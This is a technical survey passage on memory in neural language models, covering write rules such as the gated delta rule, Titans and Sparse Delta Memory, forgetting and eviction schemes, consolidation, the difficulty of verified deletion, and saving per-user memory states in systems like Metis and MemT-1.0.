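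Under the published Titans equations, the memory state can change at every token, because the forget gate and momentum act on it even when a token brings no surprise. Google Research's own summary, *Titans + MIRAS*, is also looser than the equations. It says the model updates its long-term memory "selectively", with only the most novel information. If updates required a minimum level of surprise, a page of routine text could leave the memory state unchanged.

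### Attempts to reproduce Titans

Behrouz and colleagues published no code with the paper. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) wrote their own version and had to decide several details that the paper left open, such as how many attention heads to use and whether to predict from all chunks of a text or only the last. They tested the design on filling in hidden words in news articles, recommending films and forecasting time series.

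The model did better with the memory than without it, but it did not consistently beat established models. In film recommendation, the memory raised the mean reciprocal rank, which measures how near the top of the list the right film appears, from 0.34 to 0.44. BERT4Rec, a standard model for the task, scored 0.45. Accuracy at predicting hidden words was 5.5% with the memory, 5.2% without it and 5.6% for a baseline similar to BERT. We can learn little from accuracies this low about language models of useful size. The researchers mainly blamed the need to cut texts into short chunks, which limited how far attention could reach.

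Another experiment froze the backbone of a trained model and updated only the memory, using the inner loss, to test whether writing alone could improve the model. After 50 passes over the data, the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further updates slowly made them worse. One possible reason is that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values suited to an earlier state of the memory.

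This result is compatible with the finding that the memory recalls items from a text, because learning to return stored values is a different task from getting better at language in general. *ATLAS* (2025), which extends Titans by measuring surprise over a window of tokens instead of one, makes a similar distinction. It uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training" because typically no learning or skill carries over once the memory is cleared.

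*Titan-Llama* shows that writing to memory can be useful even when the original model's weights are frozen, if the added parts are trained. Sarah Pan and Ali Behrouz started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. In its first four layers, they restricted attention to segments (512 tokens long in most tests) and added small memory networks to carry information from earlier segments. They then trained only the added parts, about 17 million parameters, to predict the next token. Accuracy on QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles and stories, was 23.9% with segmented attention alone, 40.5% with the memory and 43.3% for the original model. On questions about long medical records, the corresponding scores were 14.5%, 40.8% and 54.3%.

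The layers above the first four could still attend to the whole text. When Pan and Behrouz restricted those too, so that information from earlier segments could arrive only through the memory, accuracy on QuALITY fell to 35.2%. That was still better than the 26.8% without memory, but the model could no longer reliably retrieve particular facts from earlier segments. Much of the recall in the main version therefore seems to depend on the remaining full attention. Behrouz is the lead author of Titans, so the study is not an independent check.

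### Sparse Delta Memory

A matrix or a small network has limited room, and in the designs above each write can alter all of it. Enlarging the memory therefore makes every write more expensive. Cabannes and colleagues, most of them at Meta's FAIR laboratory, avoid this by applying the gated delta rule to a few rows of a very large table. For each token, every head of the layer does the following:

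1. It selects 64 rows to write and, separately, 64 rows to read, using product keys as in the layers of Lample and colleagues. Each selected row gets a weight.
2. It shrinks the 64 write rows by the forget gate α. No other row changes.
3. It reads the weighted sum of these rows, ṽ, which is what the memory currently returns for this key.
4. It adds β(v − ṽ) to each write row, multiplied by that row's weight.
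5. It returns the weighted sum of the 64 read rows.

If the table had only 64 rows and the layer used all of them, this would be Gated DeltaNet. The arithmetic for reading and writing is the same for any number of rows. In the model with 8 billion parameters, each head has 230,400 rows, and the tables hold about 8 billion numbers in total, while the matrices of the comparable Gated DeltaNet model hold 2.2 million.

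The table's initial contents are learned during training, so it holds general knowledge before the model reads the first token. Writes then modify those contents. The table is therefore both a learned table, like those in *Memory Layers at Scale*, and a working memory for the current text.

To compare designs, Cabannes and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Every model used attention over the last 128 tokens in three out of four layers, and the remaining layers used Sparse Delta Memory, Gated DeltaNet or full attention. The researchers matched Sparse Delta Memory and Gated DeltaNet in computation per token and in parameters, excluding the initial contents of the table. They tested the models on RULER, a set of artificial recall tasks, at lengths from 4,000 to 131,000 tokens.

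| Test | Sparse Delta Memory | Gated DeltaNet | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, average of 13 tasks | 50.3 | 34.3 | 61.3 |
| One long random identifier in filler text | 74.9 | 32.6 | 70.1 |
| Several queries about one text | 68.6 | 31.2 | 73.0 |
| One number among hundreds of similar entries | 4.7 | 1.0 | 58.0 |
| TriviaQA | 59.1 | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| Average of 15 short tasks | 56.8 | 55.7 | 56.7 |
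| NLL on ordinary text (lower is better) | 2.253 | 2.298 | 2.285 |

The larger state seems to help mainly with recall, and the learned starting contents with short tasks. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet averaged 20.1 on RULER. Sparse Delta Memory averaged 28.0 with an empty table and 31.4 with a learned one, so most of the gain in recall came from the size of the state. On the short tasks, Gated DeltaNet scored 37.9, compared with 37.3 for the empty table and 38.5 for the learned one. The better knowledge scores therefore probably come more from the extra trained parameters than from the ability to write to the table. None of the baselines had a read-only table of the same size, which would have separated the two effects.

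A training step took 16% longer than with Gated DeltaNet, despite equal arithmetic, because the processor has to fetch rows from a much larger memory. When generating text, the model was faster than full attention beyond roughly 32,000 tokens of context, and 1.3 times as fast at 131,000.

### Why similar entries get lost

The score of 4.7 comes from a task where the text consists entirely of lines that each assign a seven-digit number to a pair of words, and the model must return the number for one pair. To find out why this is so hard, Cabannes and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter models 200 such entries and changed only the type of key, which is the word pair in the original task. The table shows the percentage of exact answers. UUIDs are long random identifiers made of digits and letters.

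| Model | UUIDs as keys | Numbers | Different words | Different letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Delta Memory | 3 | 7 | 19 | 30 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Full attention | 99 | 99 | 90 | 95 |

The paper concludes that similar keys select many of the same rows, so entries overwrite one another. This would explain why accuracy is ten times higher with letters as keys than with UUIDs, although the table stays the same size. The paper also concludes that a memory of fixed size has to compress the text. Even with the most distinct keys, Sparse Delta Memory is far less accurate than full attention, which keeps every token.

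The evidence for the first is better. With numbers and UUIDs, a state 3,600 times as large gave hardly any advantage over Gated DeltaNet, so a larger state helped little where keys collided. Two hundred short entries also contain very little information relative to a table of 8 billion numbers. After special training, the same design could store a text of 16,000 tokens and reproduce it in full.

A further experiment suggests that much of the problem lies in what the models have learned to write. Cabannes and colleagues trained all three models for 400 more steps, mostly on this kind of task, with texts of up to 8,000 tokens. On texts of 4,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 18.4% to 98.8% for Sparse Delta Memory and from 4.6% to 92.8% for Gated DeltaNet. A text of that length holds roughly 175 entries, nearly as many as in the test with 200, so Gated DeltaNet's small matrices evidently had enough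 room for them.

Memory size mattered more on longer texts. At 16,000 tokens, Sparse Delta Memory answered 66.8% of questions correctly after the extra training, compared with 8.0% for Gated DeltaNet and 96.6% for full attention. At 32,000 tokens, the figures fell to 29.6%, 1.6% and 87.4%, respectively. These texts were longer than any in the extra training, so the decline could reflect both insufficient memory and a failure to generalise to greater lengths.

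Preventing all collisions would do harm, because collisions also let the model update facts. In another test, where a text changed one entity's value several times, successive writes went to the same rows at least 130 times as often as chance would predict, and the model gave the latest value in 47 of 48 trials. The memory has to write a revised fact to the old rows but store a merely similar fact in new ones. With the delta rule, this depends entirely on how similar the two keys are.

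Better addressing can improve performance. Cabannes and colleagues also tried keys made of four parts instead of two, which let them use 30 heads instead of four with a table of similar total size. The RULER average rose from 53.9 to 56.7, but accuracy fell from 80.4% to 55.9% on tracking the values of variables, a task the researchers consider noisy.

### When and where to write

These designs differ in how often they write, what sets the strength of a write, and how much of the memory each write can change. Tensor Cache, in the last row of the table, comes from a 2026 paper of the same name by Swain, Han and colleagues.

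| Design | When it writes | What sets the strength | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | Every token | Learned gate | The whole matrix |
| Titans | Every token | Surprise, learned gates and momentum | The whole memory network |
| *Titan-Llama* | Every chunk, usually 512 tokens | Surprise, learned gates and momentum | The whole memory network |
| Sparse Delta Memory | Every token | Learned gate | 64 rows per head |
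| Tensor Cache | When a token leaves the attention window | One fixed number per head | The whole matrix |

Writing after every token keeps the memory current, but each write depends on the result of the one before, which slows training on hardware that works best on many tokens at once. A common solution is to process tokens in chunks and compute all the gradients in a chunk from the memory state at its start. In the example with the revised value, the blur returns if both values arrive in one chunk. The system computes both differences against the still-empty memory, so it writes both values in full and the reading is again (10, 10).

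Results from *Titan-Llama* fit this explanation. On a task with several similar keys in 4,000 tokens, accuracy was 91.3% with chunks of 512 tokens and 66.3% with chunks of 2,048, even though longer chunks let attention cover more of the text directly. The longer chunks were better for questions about long articles and medical records. Those questions may depend less on single entries and more on attending to a long passage at once.

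When the memory is a matrix or a table, writing in chunks can avoid this error. Cabannes and colleagues solve a small system of equations for each chunk, which gives the same result as writing the tokens one by one. This method doesn't apply to a multi-layer memory network, because the gradient depends on the current weights in a more complicated way.

Swain and colleagues identified a worse shortcut, which averages a chunk's keys and values separately and writes a single outer product of the two averages. This pairs every key with every value, so a chunk of 32 tokens produces 32 real pairs and 992 false ones. A model trained this way failed to learn to recall a fact when the question about it fell within the same chunk. Adding up the 32 separate outer products, with less weight for older ones, avoids the false pairs and takes the same amount of computation.

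Tensor Cache writes a token to memory only when it drops out of the window of recent tokens that attention covers. The system then adds the token's key and value to a matrix. A token is therefore available either exactly, through attention, or in compressed form, through the matrix, but not both. By default, Tensor Cache uses the additive rule with a constant decay, so a revised fact blends with the old one. Unlike in the designs with learned gates, the strength of a write doesn't depend on what the token contributes.

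In a model with 130 million parameters and a window of 512 tokens, Tensor Cache reached an NLL of 5.14 on web text 32 times longer than the training length. A model that kept every token scored 6.00, but it is a weak baseline because the text ran far beyond the positions it was trained to handle. Both scores are poor for a language model. During training, the system writes every token to the matrix, including those still in the window, so the matrix holds more than it does in use.

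Sparse Delta Memory writes to only a few rows for each token, which limits how much of the memory one token can change. Over a text of 8,000 tokens, one head wrote to about 1,200 of the 230,400 rows and another to about 30,000. Writing to fewer rows can also hurt performance. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, reducing the number of rows written from 64 to 32 while still reading 64 lowered the average score on six RULER tasks from 41.8% to 35.0%.

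Fast-weight Product Key Memory (Zhao and Jones, 2026) combines the two main ideas by using test-time training to update a product-key table. Cabannes and colleagues point out that its results cover only models with up to 100 million non-embedding parameters and include no comparison at equal compute. It is therefore unclear whether gradient writes to a sparse table work better than the simpler delta rule in larger models.

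## What is forgotten, and by what rule?

A fixed-size memory can't keep everything written to it. How much it holds depends on what counts as remembering, and the rule for making room determines what it loses first.

### How much a matrix can hold

If a memory has two-dimensional keys and single numbers as values, its whole content is one row, S. Storing 10 under the key (1, 0) and 20 under (0, 1) gives S = (10, 20), and both readings are exact. Any third key is a weighted sum of these two, so the memory returns 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 22 for (0.6, 0.8) before anything is stored there. Storing 30 under that key with the delta rule changes S to (14.8, 26.4). The third reading is now correct, but the first two have become 14.8 and 26.4. No write rule can make all three exact, because the third reading always equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second.

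The same holds in d dimensions, where any key can be built from d independent keys. A matrix can therefore hold at most d arbitrary associations exactly, a limit that *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) applied to linear attention. The additive rule reaches this limit only if the keys are at right angles. For N pairs with keys in random directions, *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* estimates a noise-to-signal ratio of about N/d. With 128-dimensional keys, the noise is about a tenth of the signal at 13 pairs and about equal to it at 128. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) counts it as an advantage that an overfull matrix gets worse gradually instead of evicting whole entries, as other memories do.

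Often it is enough for the right answer to score higher than the alternatives, without the memory returning the exact value. Capacity depends sharply on which of the two is required, according to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026). For factual recall, *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a limit of p facts, where p log p = d²/2. With d = 128, that is about 1,160 facts, nine times the limit for exact recall. These results describe the best possible matrix for a whole set of facts, so a memory that writes them one at a time may hold fewer.

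A larger memory doesn't always help. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) separates retrieval error into a part that shrinks as the memory grows and a part caused by similarity between keys. In a simplified model of memories such as Titans, *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) finds that interference grows with the number of facts multiplied by the similarity of their keys. This fits the test by Cabannes and colleagues in which even a very large table failed on long random identifiers.

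### Decay and forget gates

The simplest way to make room is to multiply the whole memory by a constant α, slightly below 1, before every write. After n further writes, a fraction αⁿ of the old content remains, so its half-life is ln 2 / (−ln α) writes.

| Factor per write | Writes until half remains | Writes until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 |
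| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 46,049 |

If the model writes after every token, a decay factor of 0.999 per write halves a memory's strength within about a page of text. If it writes once per 512-token chunk, the same factor gives a half-life of about 355,000 tokens. Uniform decay loses the oldest content first, however useful it is. A stronger write raises an item's initial strength, but the item fades at the same rate.

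Gated DeltaNet computes its gates from the input, and the share of a stored item that remains is the product of all the gates since it was written. After a thousand tokens with a gate of 0.9999, 90% of the item remains, and a single token with a gate of 0.1 then reduces that share to 9%. The half-life therefore depends on the text. A low gate shrinks facts from the previous sentence and the first page by the same proportion, unless the design computes separate gates for different parts of the memory, as RWKV-7 does.

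Without a forget gate, the delta rule first overwrites the content that most resembles the new text, however old that content is. A fact about the main topic of a conversation may therefore soon change, while one about an obscure subject may last through thousands of writes.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Connected*, present a framework called MIRAS that derives such gates from an optimisation problem. Each write chooses a new memory W that fits the latest token, stays close to the previous memory and doesn't grow too large. With squared distances, W minimises

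⟨W − Wₜ₋₁, ∇ℓ⟩ + ‖W − Wₜ₋₁‖² / 2η + ‖W‖² / 2a

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error on the new token. The second term is local retention, which penalises any departure from the previous state, and the third is global retention, which penalises size. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Wₜ = (a / (a + η)) (Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ)

The update is a gradient step followed by decay. With η = 0.1 and a = 9.9, the decay factor is 0.99. A larger η makes the memory learn more from each token and forget faster.

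Nearly all existing designs use squared penalties or something close to them, and MIRAS offers alternatives. Its Yaad variant limits the size of a write once the error passes a threshold, so one very unusual token can't displace much old content, whereas in Titans the most surprising tokens cause the largest changes. The Memora variant keeps the weights positive with a fixed sum, so one weight can grow only if others shrink. If nothing new arrives and the retention factor is below 1, the weights drift towards equality instead of zero. A third variant, Moneta, replaces the squares with other powers.

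### Replacing whole slots

A memory made of separate slots can forget one slot and leave the others untouched. Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2026), in *ELMUR*, built such a memory for robots and other agents that see only part of their surroundings. Each layer has M slots, and the model processes its observations in segments of L steps. After each segment, it writes to an empty slot if there is one. Otherwise it chooses the slot with the oldest write and blends the new content into it:

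m ← λ m_new + (1 − λ) m

After k overwrites, (1 − λ)ᵏ of the original content remains. With 20 slots, segments of 10 steps and λ = 0.1, each slot changes once every 200 steps and the half-life of its content is about 1,300 steps. Because every update is an average, the values can't grow without limit.

Cherepanov and colleagues call the rule "least recently used", but each slot records only when the model last wrote to it. Even if the model reads a slot at every step, it still overwrites that slot once its last write is the oldest. Once the memory is full, the model therefore overwrites the slots in a fixed order, and with λ = 1 it would discard its oldest segment each time.

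ELMUR nevertheless retained a cue through corridors of up to a million steps, with a 100% success rate. The half-life applies only to content that is left to decay. ELMUR computes a slot's new content partly from what the slot already holds, so it can learn to copy an important cue forward at each overwrite. How long something lasts depends on both λ and what the network has learned to copy.

MemoryLLM attaches a pool of memory vectors to every layer of a language model and drops old vectors at random. Each chunk of text adds 256 new vectors per layer and removes 256 old ones. In a pool of 12,800, every vector has a 98% chance of surviving each write, which gives a half-life of 34 writes, or about 17,500 tokens in chunks of 512. The average loss follows the same curve as uniform decay, but each vector is either intact or gone. Because a passage is spread over 256 vectors, it is lost piece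 by piece and can remain usable for some time. In tests reported in *M+* (Wang, Krotov and colleagues, 2025), a model with this pool could still answer questions about a passage after about 50,000 further tokens, when at most 14% of the passage's vectors should have been left.

M+ moves the dropped vectors to a long-term store in ordinary computer memory, and a trained retriever brings 2,560 of them back in each layer for a given query. This extended recall to more than 160,000 tokens. The store holds up to 150,000 vectors per layer and discards the oldest when full. It held only about 81,000 at the end of the test, so M+ had not yet discarded any permanently. But the retriever found only about 30% of the relevant vectors in the store, compared with 3% for random selection, so M+ in effect forgot information that it still stored. On shorter documents, M+ averaged 32.8 on a set of question-answering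 tasks, below the plain Llama model's 35.8.

None of these rules depends on whether an entry will be needed. In *State Space Attention*, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained a small network to choose what to evict. Whenever the memory is full, this scorer compares the new chunk with all the stored ones and evicts the chunk with the lowest score. In one test, a model that could read only 128 tokens at a time had to reproduce a marked passage from a sequence of 3,072 tokens. It succeeded in 98.7% of cases with the learned scorer, compared with 2.9% with random eviction and 0% when the oldest chunk was dropped. Gated DeltaNet scored 100%, since everything after the passage was noise that it could ignore. In a 400-million-parameter model, the scorer at first followed a fixed rule based on position and became selective only after training on long tasks.

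### Replacing outdated information

A memory that can keep a cue for a million steps may still be unable to replace it when it becomes outdated. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov et al., 2026) introduces two tasks to test this. In one, Endless T-Maze, an agent sees a left or right cue at the start of a corridor and has to turn that way at the end. The next corridor brings a new cue, which makes the old one useless. Corridor length is either fixed or random up to a maximum.

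The experiment compared an LSTM, a recurrent network with a learned forget gate, with three newer designs. FFM stores traces that decay exponentially, SHM learns which parts of a matrix to strengthen or weaken, and GTrXL is a Transformer that caches earlier vectors. The table shows the percentage of mazes each agent completed, averaged over ten training runs, when the maximum length was 10.

| Corridor length | Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
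|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 43 | 50 |
| Fixed | 3 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 16 |
| Fixed | 10 | 83 | 73 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Random | 1 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 57 | 24 |
| Random | 3 | 98 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| Random | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

FFM's results are the clearest evidence that retention and rewriting are different abilities. When corridor lengths were random, it completed every maze with one corridor and none with three. A fixed decay schedule may work when cues arrive at regular intervals but fail when the intervals vary. Guessing at three junctions would succeed one time in eight, and both FFM and SHM did worse than that, so they probably failed at more than choosing a direction. GTrXL's results are weaker evidence about rewriting, because it did no better than guessing with a single corridor. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that it trains poorly when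 rewards are rare.

They also tested a plain recurrent network, which has no gates, and a GRU, which has fewer gates than an LSTM. The plain network succeeded in only a few settings. The GRU did better but adapted less well than the LSTM to corridor lengths it hadn't trained on. This supports the idea that a learned forget gate helps with rewriting, though the networks differ in other ways too.

In the second task, Color-Cubes, an agent has to find cubes of given colours on a grid while other cubes jump to new positions. After a jump, the medium version shows the agent the colours and new positions, and the extreme version shows only the positions. The agent has to revise some memory entries and preserve others that may matter later. Every agent scored zero on both versions, so the results don't show whether the agents had poor memory or failed to learn the rest of the game. Even with one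 cube that never moved, the LSTM succeeded only 52% of the time, while the three newer designs always succeeded.

All of these were small agents trained with reinforcement learning, and none used the delta rule. Sparse Delta Memory does use it and nearly always returned the latest value of a revised fact, but that test involved one entity at a time.

### Moving content to slower memory

Another way to make room is to transfer content to a part of the model that changes less often, then overwrite the original. Researchers call this consolidation, after the process by which human memories become stable. Nested Learning, a framework from Behrouz and others, replaces the single feed-forward network in a Transformer block with a chain of networks that update at different rates. One might change every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. The slower network may still hold what the faster one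 has forgotten, but its capacity is also limited, so it eventually has to overwrite content too.

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, an announcement of 27 October 2026, presents a way to add room during periods when the model takes in no new data. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, give the full design. It works on the feed-forward weights themselves, not on a separate table. When a fast network is due for an update, the system does the following:

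1. It computes the update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small new set of weights, called an expert, to the next slower network. It trains only this expert, so that the model with the pending update behaves like the model before it.
3. It applies the update, switches on the new expert, and clears any experts that earlier sleep periods added to the fast network.

The model generates the training text for step 2 itself, so a fact that rarely appears in this text might not transfer well, although the paper's experiments don't isolate this risk. In a second phase, called "dreaming", the model writes practice material about what it recently learned. The system fine-tunes a copy of the model on each piece and rewards the model for pieces that improve the copy's performance.

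In one experiment, a model learned from 200 passages and then answered questions without seeing the passages. Accuracy was 31.9% before learning, 32.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 46.2% with the full sleep method. Without dreaming it was 36.2%, so most of the gain came from the practice material. SEAL, an earlier method that also trains on self-written text, reached 43.2%. Leaving out the additional expert lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on three mathematics tests by only about one point each, though these tests don't measure forgetting.

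Better evidence on forgetting comes from a test in which models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of what it had gained. A model using the sleep method kept more with each added stage of consolidation, and with three stages it did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

The method avoids some overwriting by adding parameters, so it doesn't remove the limit on a memory of fixed size. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building the spare experts into the model from the start and keeping them switched off until needed. In that case the spare experts eventually run out, and there is no slower network to receive the slowest network's content.

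Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Consolidator*, tested a much smaller transfer between two sets of memory slots. Their August 2026 model saw eight examples of a rule such as "add 3, keep the last digit", consolidated its short-term slots into long-term ones, and cleared both the short-term slots and the key-value cache. It then saw examples of a different rule under the same address and repeated the consolidation and clearing. The final question was about the new rule.

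Adding the short-term content directly to the long-term slots was only 18.3% accurate, little better than the 10% expected from guessing a digit. Adding one rule to another blends them, much as the additive write rule blends an old value with a new one. Transforming the content with a small trained network before adding it raised accuracy to 87.0%. This network had 12,350 of the model's 30 million parameters, and the rest were frozen. Accuracy was only 44.4% in a version where the long-term content could be read but didn't help select the slots for later reads and writes.

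The trained network preserved the first rule less well than plain copying did. After the first consolidation, it answered correctly 50.5% of the time, compared with 86.9% for copying. Training had rewarded only the final answer, so the network had learned to make the second rule override the first. Goo and colleagues regard the experiment as a proof of concept and make no claims about ordinary language.

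### Forgetting and deletion

All of these rules are meant to free capacity, so it doesn't matter exactly what they remove as long as the model still performs well. Deletion, by contrast, targets a specific item that a person wants removed or a law requires removing. European data protection law, for example, gives people a right to have personal data erased in certain circumstances. Deletion has to remove every trace of the item, and someone has to be able to check that it worked. Wang and colleagues warn that memories like theirs could store sensitive information for longer than intended.

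Decay doesn't provide this guarantee. After n writes with a gate α above zero, the old content is scaled by αⁿ, which is small but still positive. Anyone who knew the gates and the later writes could subtract those writes, divide by αⁿ and recover the old content, apart from rounding error. Rounding may eventually destroy it, at a point that depends on the number format and on everything written since. The faded content may even remain readable, because later steps in the network can rescale a weak vector to normal size. In the MIRAS paper, Behrouz and colleagues prefer the term "retention gate" to "forget gate" because, in their view, the model may stop retaining its past state, but no separate process erases it.

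Overwriting comes closer, because with β = 1 and no rounding, the delta rule completely removes the value stored under the exact key being written. But a deletion request will often use different words from the original text, and so produce a different key. Suppose the two-dimensional memory holds only the value 10 under (1, 0), and the deletion request produces the key (0.8, 0.6). Writing zero there changes S from (10, 0) to (3.6, −4.8). The new key now returns zero, but the original still returns 3.6. Someone who checked using only the wording of the request would wrongly conclude that the value was gone.

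Separate slots are easier to delete, but their content can spread. In State Space Attention, the model computes the stored vectors in deeper layers while earlier text is still in view, so they carry partial information about chunks it later evicts. MemoryLLM computes new vectors partly from old ones. M+ keeps the vectors that leave its main pool, and consolidation makes a second copy by design. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) uses the long-term store from M+ but groups the vectors by source document, which would let an operator find and delete all the vectors from one document. Deleting them would still leave any traces in vectors that the model computed later with that document in memory.

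Setting the whole memory to zero removes everything it held, including what the user wanted to keep. To remove one item exactly, an operator can restore a snapshot from before the item arrived and repeat all the later writes without it. This requires keeping the later text and leaving out any of it that mentions the item.

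## How can memory outlast a single conversation?

Most of the written memories described so far start empty and disappear when the text ends. A memory state is an array of numbers, so an operator can save it to a file after one conversation and load it before the next. The harder part is training a model to use a state that has built up over many conversations, when the text that produced it is no longer available.

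### Saving and updating a state

In the notation of Huang and colleagues, all users share the same backbone θ, and each user has a separate memory state φ. Serving one user then takes four steps:

1. Load the user's φ.
2. Answer the message. The blocks read φ while they process it.
3. Run the new text through the model and let the write rule compute the next φ.
4. Save φ.

Step 3 can use a forward pass alone, the ordinary computation from input to output. Fine-tuning also needs a backward pass to compute the gradients. Wu points out that updating a LoRA during use takes a full backward pass for every write, and that the training procedure must also keep running averages for each user. With forward-only writing, the compute-heavy training happens once, before release, and teaches the model how to write to memory.

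*LiveMem* (2026) adds such a memory to Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers. It uses a write rule called GDN-2, a variant of the gated delta rule with finer control. Written like the earlier rules, it is

S̄ = S Diag(a)

S ← S̄ + (w⊙v − S̄(b⊙k))kᵀ

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector a shrinks the old content, b sets how much to erase, and w sets how much to write. Gated DeltaNet uses a single number β for both erasing and writing. GDN-2 can set b to ones and w to zeros, which removes the value stored under a key without waiting for a new value to replace it.

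Each layer in *LiveMem* has 32 matrices of 128 × 128 numbers, so the whole state contains 18.9 million numbers and takes up 75 MB at 32 bits per number. A 16-bit key-value cache for the same model reaches that size after 512 tokens and keeps growing.

A saved state also has to be complete. The memory branch in *LiveMem* includes a short convolution that mixes each token with the three before it, so the saved state must contain the last three inputs as well as the matrices. *LatentPort* (2026) supports models with similar layers, and its loader does not restore either part without the other.

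### Six ways to add memory to a frozen model

A frozen model has never learned to read a memory. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (Jeong, 2026) is a pilot study of this problem using Flan-T5-XL, a model of about 3 billion parameters. Its encoder turns the input into vectors, and its decoder attends to those vectors as it produces the answer. Jeong argues that simply keeping old encoder vectors for the decoder to attend to fails because the decoder has only learned to read vectors from the current input, so a growing pile of old ones dilutes its attention. Jeong therefore trained a small adapter for the memory and left the encoder and decoder frozen.

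It compared six designs. Four of them update a memory P with the rule

P ← γP + AᵀV

where γ is a constant decay, V holds content computed from the current turn, and A contains attention weights that determine how much of each token goes to each row. V has to come from the current turn. If it came from the memory, an empty memory would stay empty forever. The fifth design adds outer products to a matrix, and the sixth writes to a few selected slots.

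The designs also differ in how the decoder reads the memory. Some convert the memory's rows into extra entries for the decoder's existing attention and rely on that attention to select the useful ones. Others search the memory in a separate step and pass only the result to the decoder. One design multiplies the memory's contribution by a number that starts at zero, so before training the model behaves exactly as it did without a memory.

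Jeong tested all six designs on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long dialogues, each spanning many sessions. The models saw only the current turn, so they could answer questions about earlier turns only from memory. The score measured what share of the gap to a perfect answer the memory closed. Three designs collapsed with a small memory, but all six scored above zero with ten times the capacity. A separate attention step and the slots worked best with the small memory, and the outer-product matrix worked best with the large one.

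A model without memory scores zero by definition, so scoring above it is a low bar. The study also used only one backbone and one dataset. In at least one of the designs, training adjusted how the model read the memory but left the write rule's matrices and decay at their starting values. Jeong presents the result as a test of feasibility and says that stronger recall would need larger models, more data and far more memory.

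### Metis

*Metis* (2026) followed in July with models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, built on Qwen3.5. It inserts a memory block with two components into Transformer layers. The Local Memory Block holds a matrix that changes and persists. The Hyper Memory Block contains the trained weights that operate on this matrix. These weights select informative tokens, compute keys and values for writing and a query for reading, and determine the update, which uses the Gated DeltaNet rule by default. When the model answers a later question, "memory attention" reads the matrix, and the block combines the result with the output of ordinary attention.

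Qwen3.5 mixes full-attention layers with linear-attention layers. *Metis* adds memory only to the full-attention layers, so the linear-attention layers work as before.

All the trained weights stay fixed while *Metis* is in use, but that is a weaker guarantee than a backbone frozen throughout training. IAAR-Shanghai's *Metis-9B*, the model card for the middle size, describes a complete set of merged weights, not an add-on for an existing copy of Qwen3.5-9B. *Metis* with its memory cleared may therefore not behave exactly like the Qwen model it came from. *MemOnce* (2026) argues that this kind of post-training often causes catastrophic forgetting in models with built-in memory, and that a fixed-size state limits how much they can hold.

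A comparison in *RPMem* (2026) gives some idea of how well *Metis* remembers. It tested four systems, all using Qwen3.5-9B, on PERMA, a set of eight-option multiple-choice questions about users' histories.

| System | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No history | 32.4 |
| Full history in the context | 78.2 |
| *Metis* | 80.2 |
| *RPMem* | 94.6 |

Surprisingly, a compressed memory did slightly better on average than the complete text, but the results were mixed. *Metis* led by 8 to 12 points in two of the four settings and trailed by about 6 in the other two. Selecting and compressing the history in advance may help when the relevant part is surrounded by a lot of other material. *RPMem* leads partly because its developers fitted one of its gates on other PERMA users, while *Metis* had no training on PERMA.

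Multiple choice is also a lenient test of memory. The model only has to rank the right option above seven others, and it did so 32% of the time with no history, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. A state too imprecise to reproduce a date or a name could still let the model pick the right option.

*Metis* describes its system as an early research system that can't fully replace external memory, and expects combinations of the two to remain important.

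### MemT-1.0

The Chinese company MemTensor released MemT-1.0 in October 2026 in two sizes, Nano with 36 billion parameters and Flash with 288 billion. MemT-1.0-Pro, which it developed with Nvidia, followed in November. *记忆张量联合英伟达推出 MemT‑1.0‑Pro 记忆原生大模型，已在 Hugging Face 开源* (杨, 2026) describes a memory block that runs alongside the backbone's attention and has the same two components as *Metis*, under the same names. Its write rule is GDN-2. An operator can save the state to a file and resume the conversation later without the original text.

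MemT differs from *Metis* in that the backbone is frozen during training as well as in use. Only the memory blocks learn. Wu gives their size as 0.45 to 3.6 billion parameters in the October release and describes two stages of training:

1. Continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens.
2. Post-training on 14 billion tokens of memory-specific data, using distillation. The frozen backbone acts as the teacher and sees the full history. The model with memory has to match the teacher's output.

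The second stage needs no hand-written answers. It penalises any difference between how the model responds from memory and how it responds with the conversation in view, including when the question comes long after the relevant passage and is worded differently. In MemTensor's tests, this stage added about 10.7 points, the largest effect of any component.

The Pro model uses Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as its backbone and has 554 billion parameters, of which 4.23 billion belong to the memory blocks. The memory state has a listed size of 13M, presumably 13 million numbers. If so, there are over 300 trained parameters for each number that changes during use, and nearly all of what MemTensor adds consists of fixed parameters for reading and writing, which all users can share.

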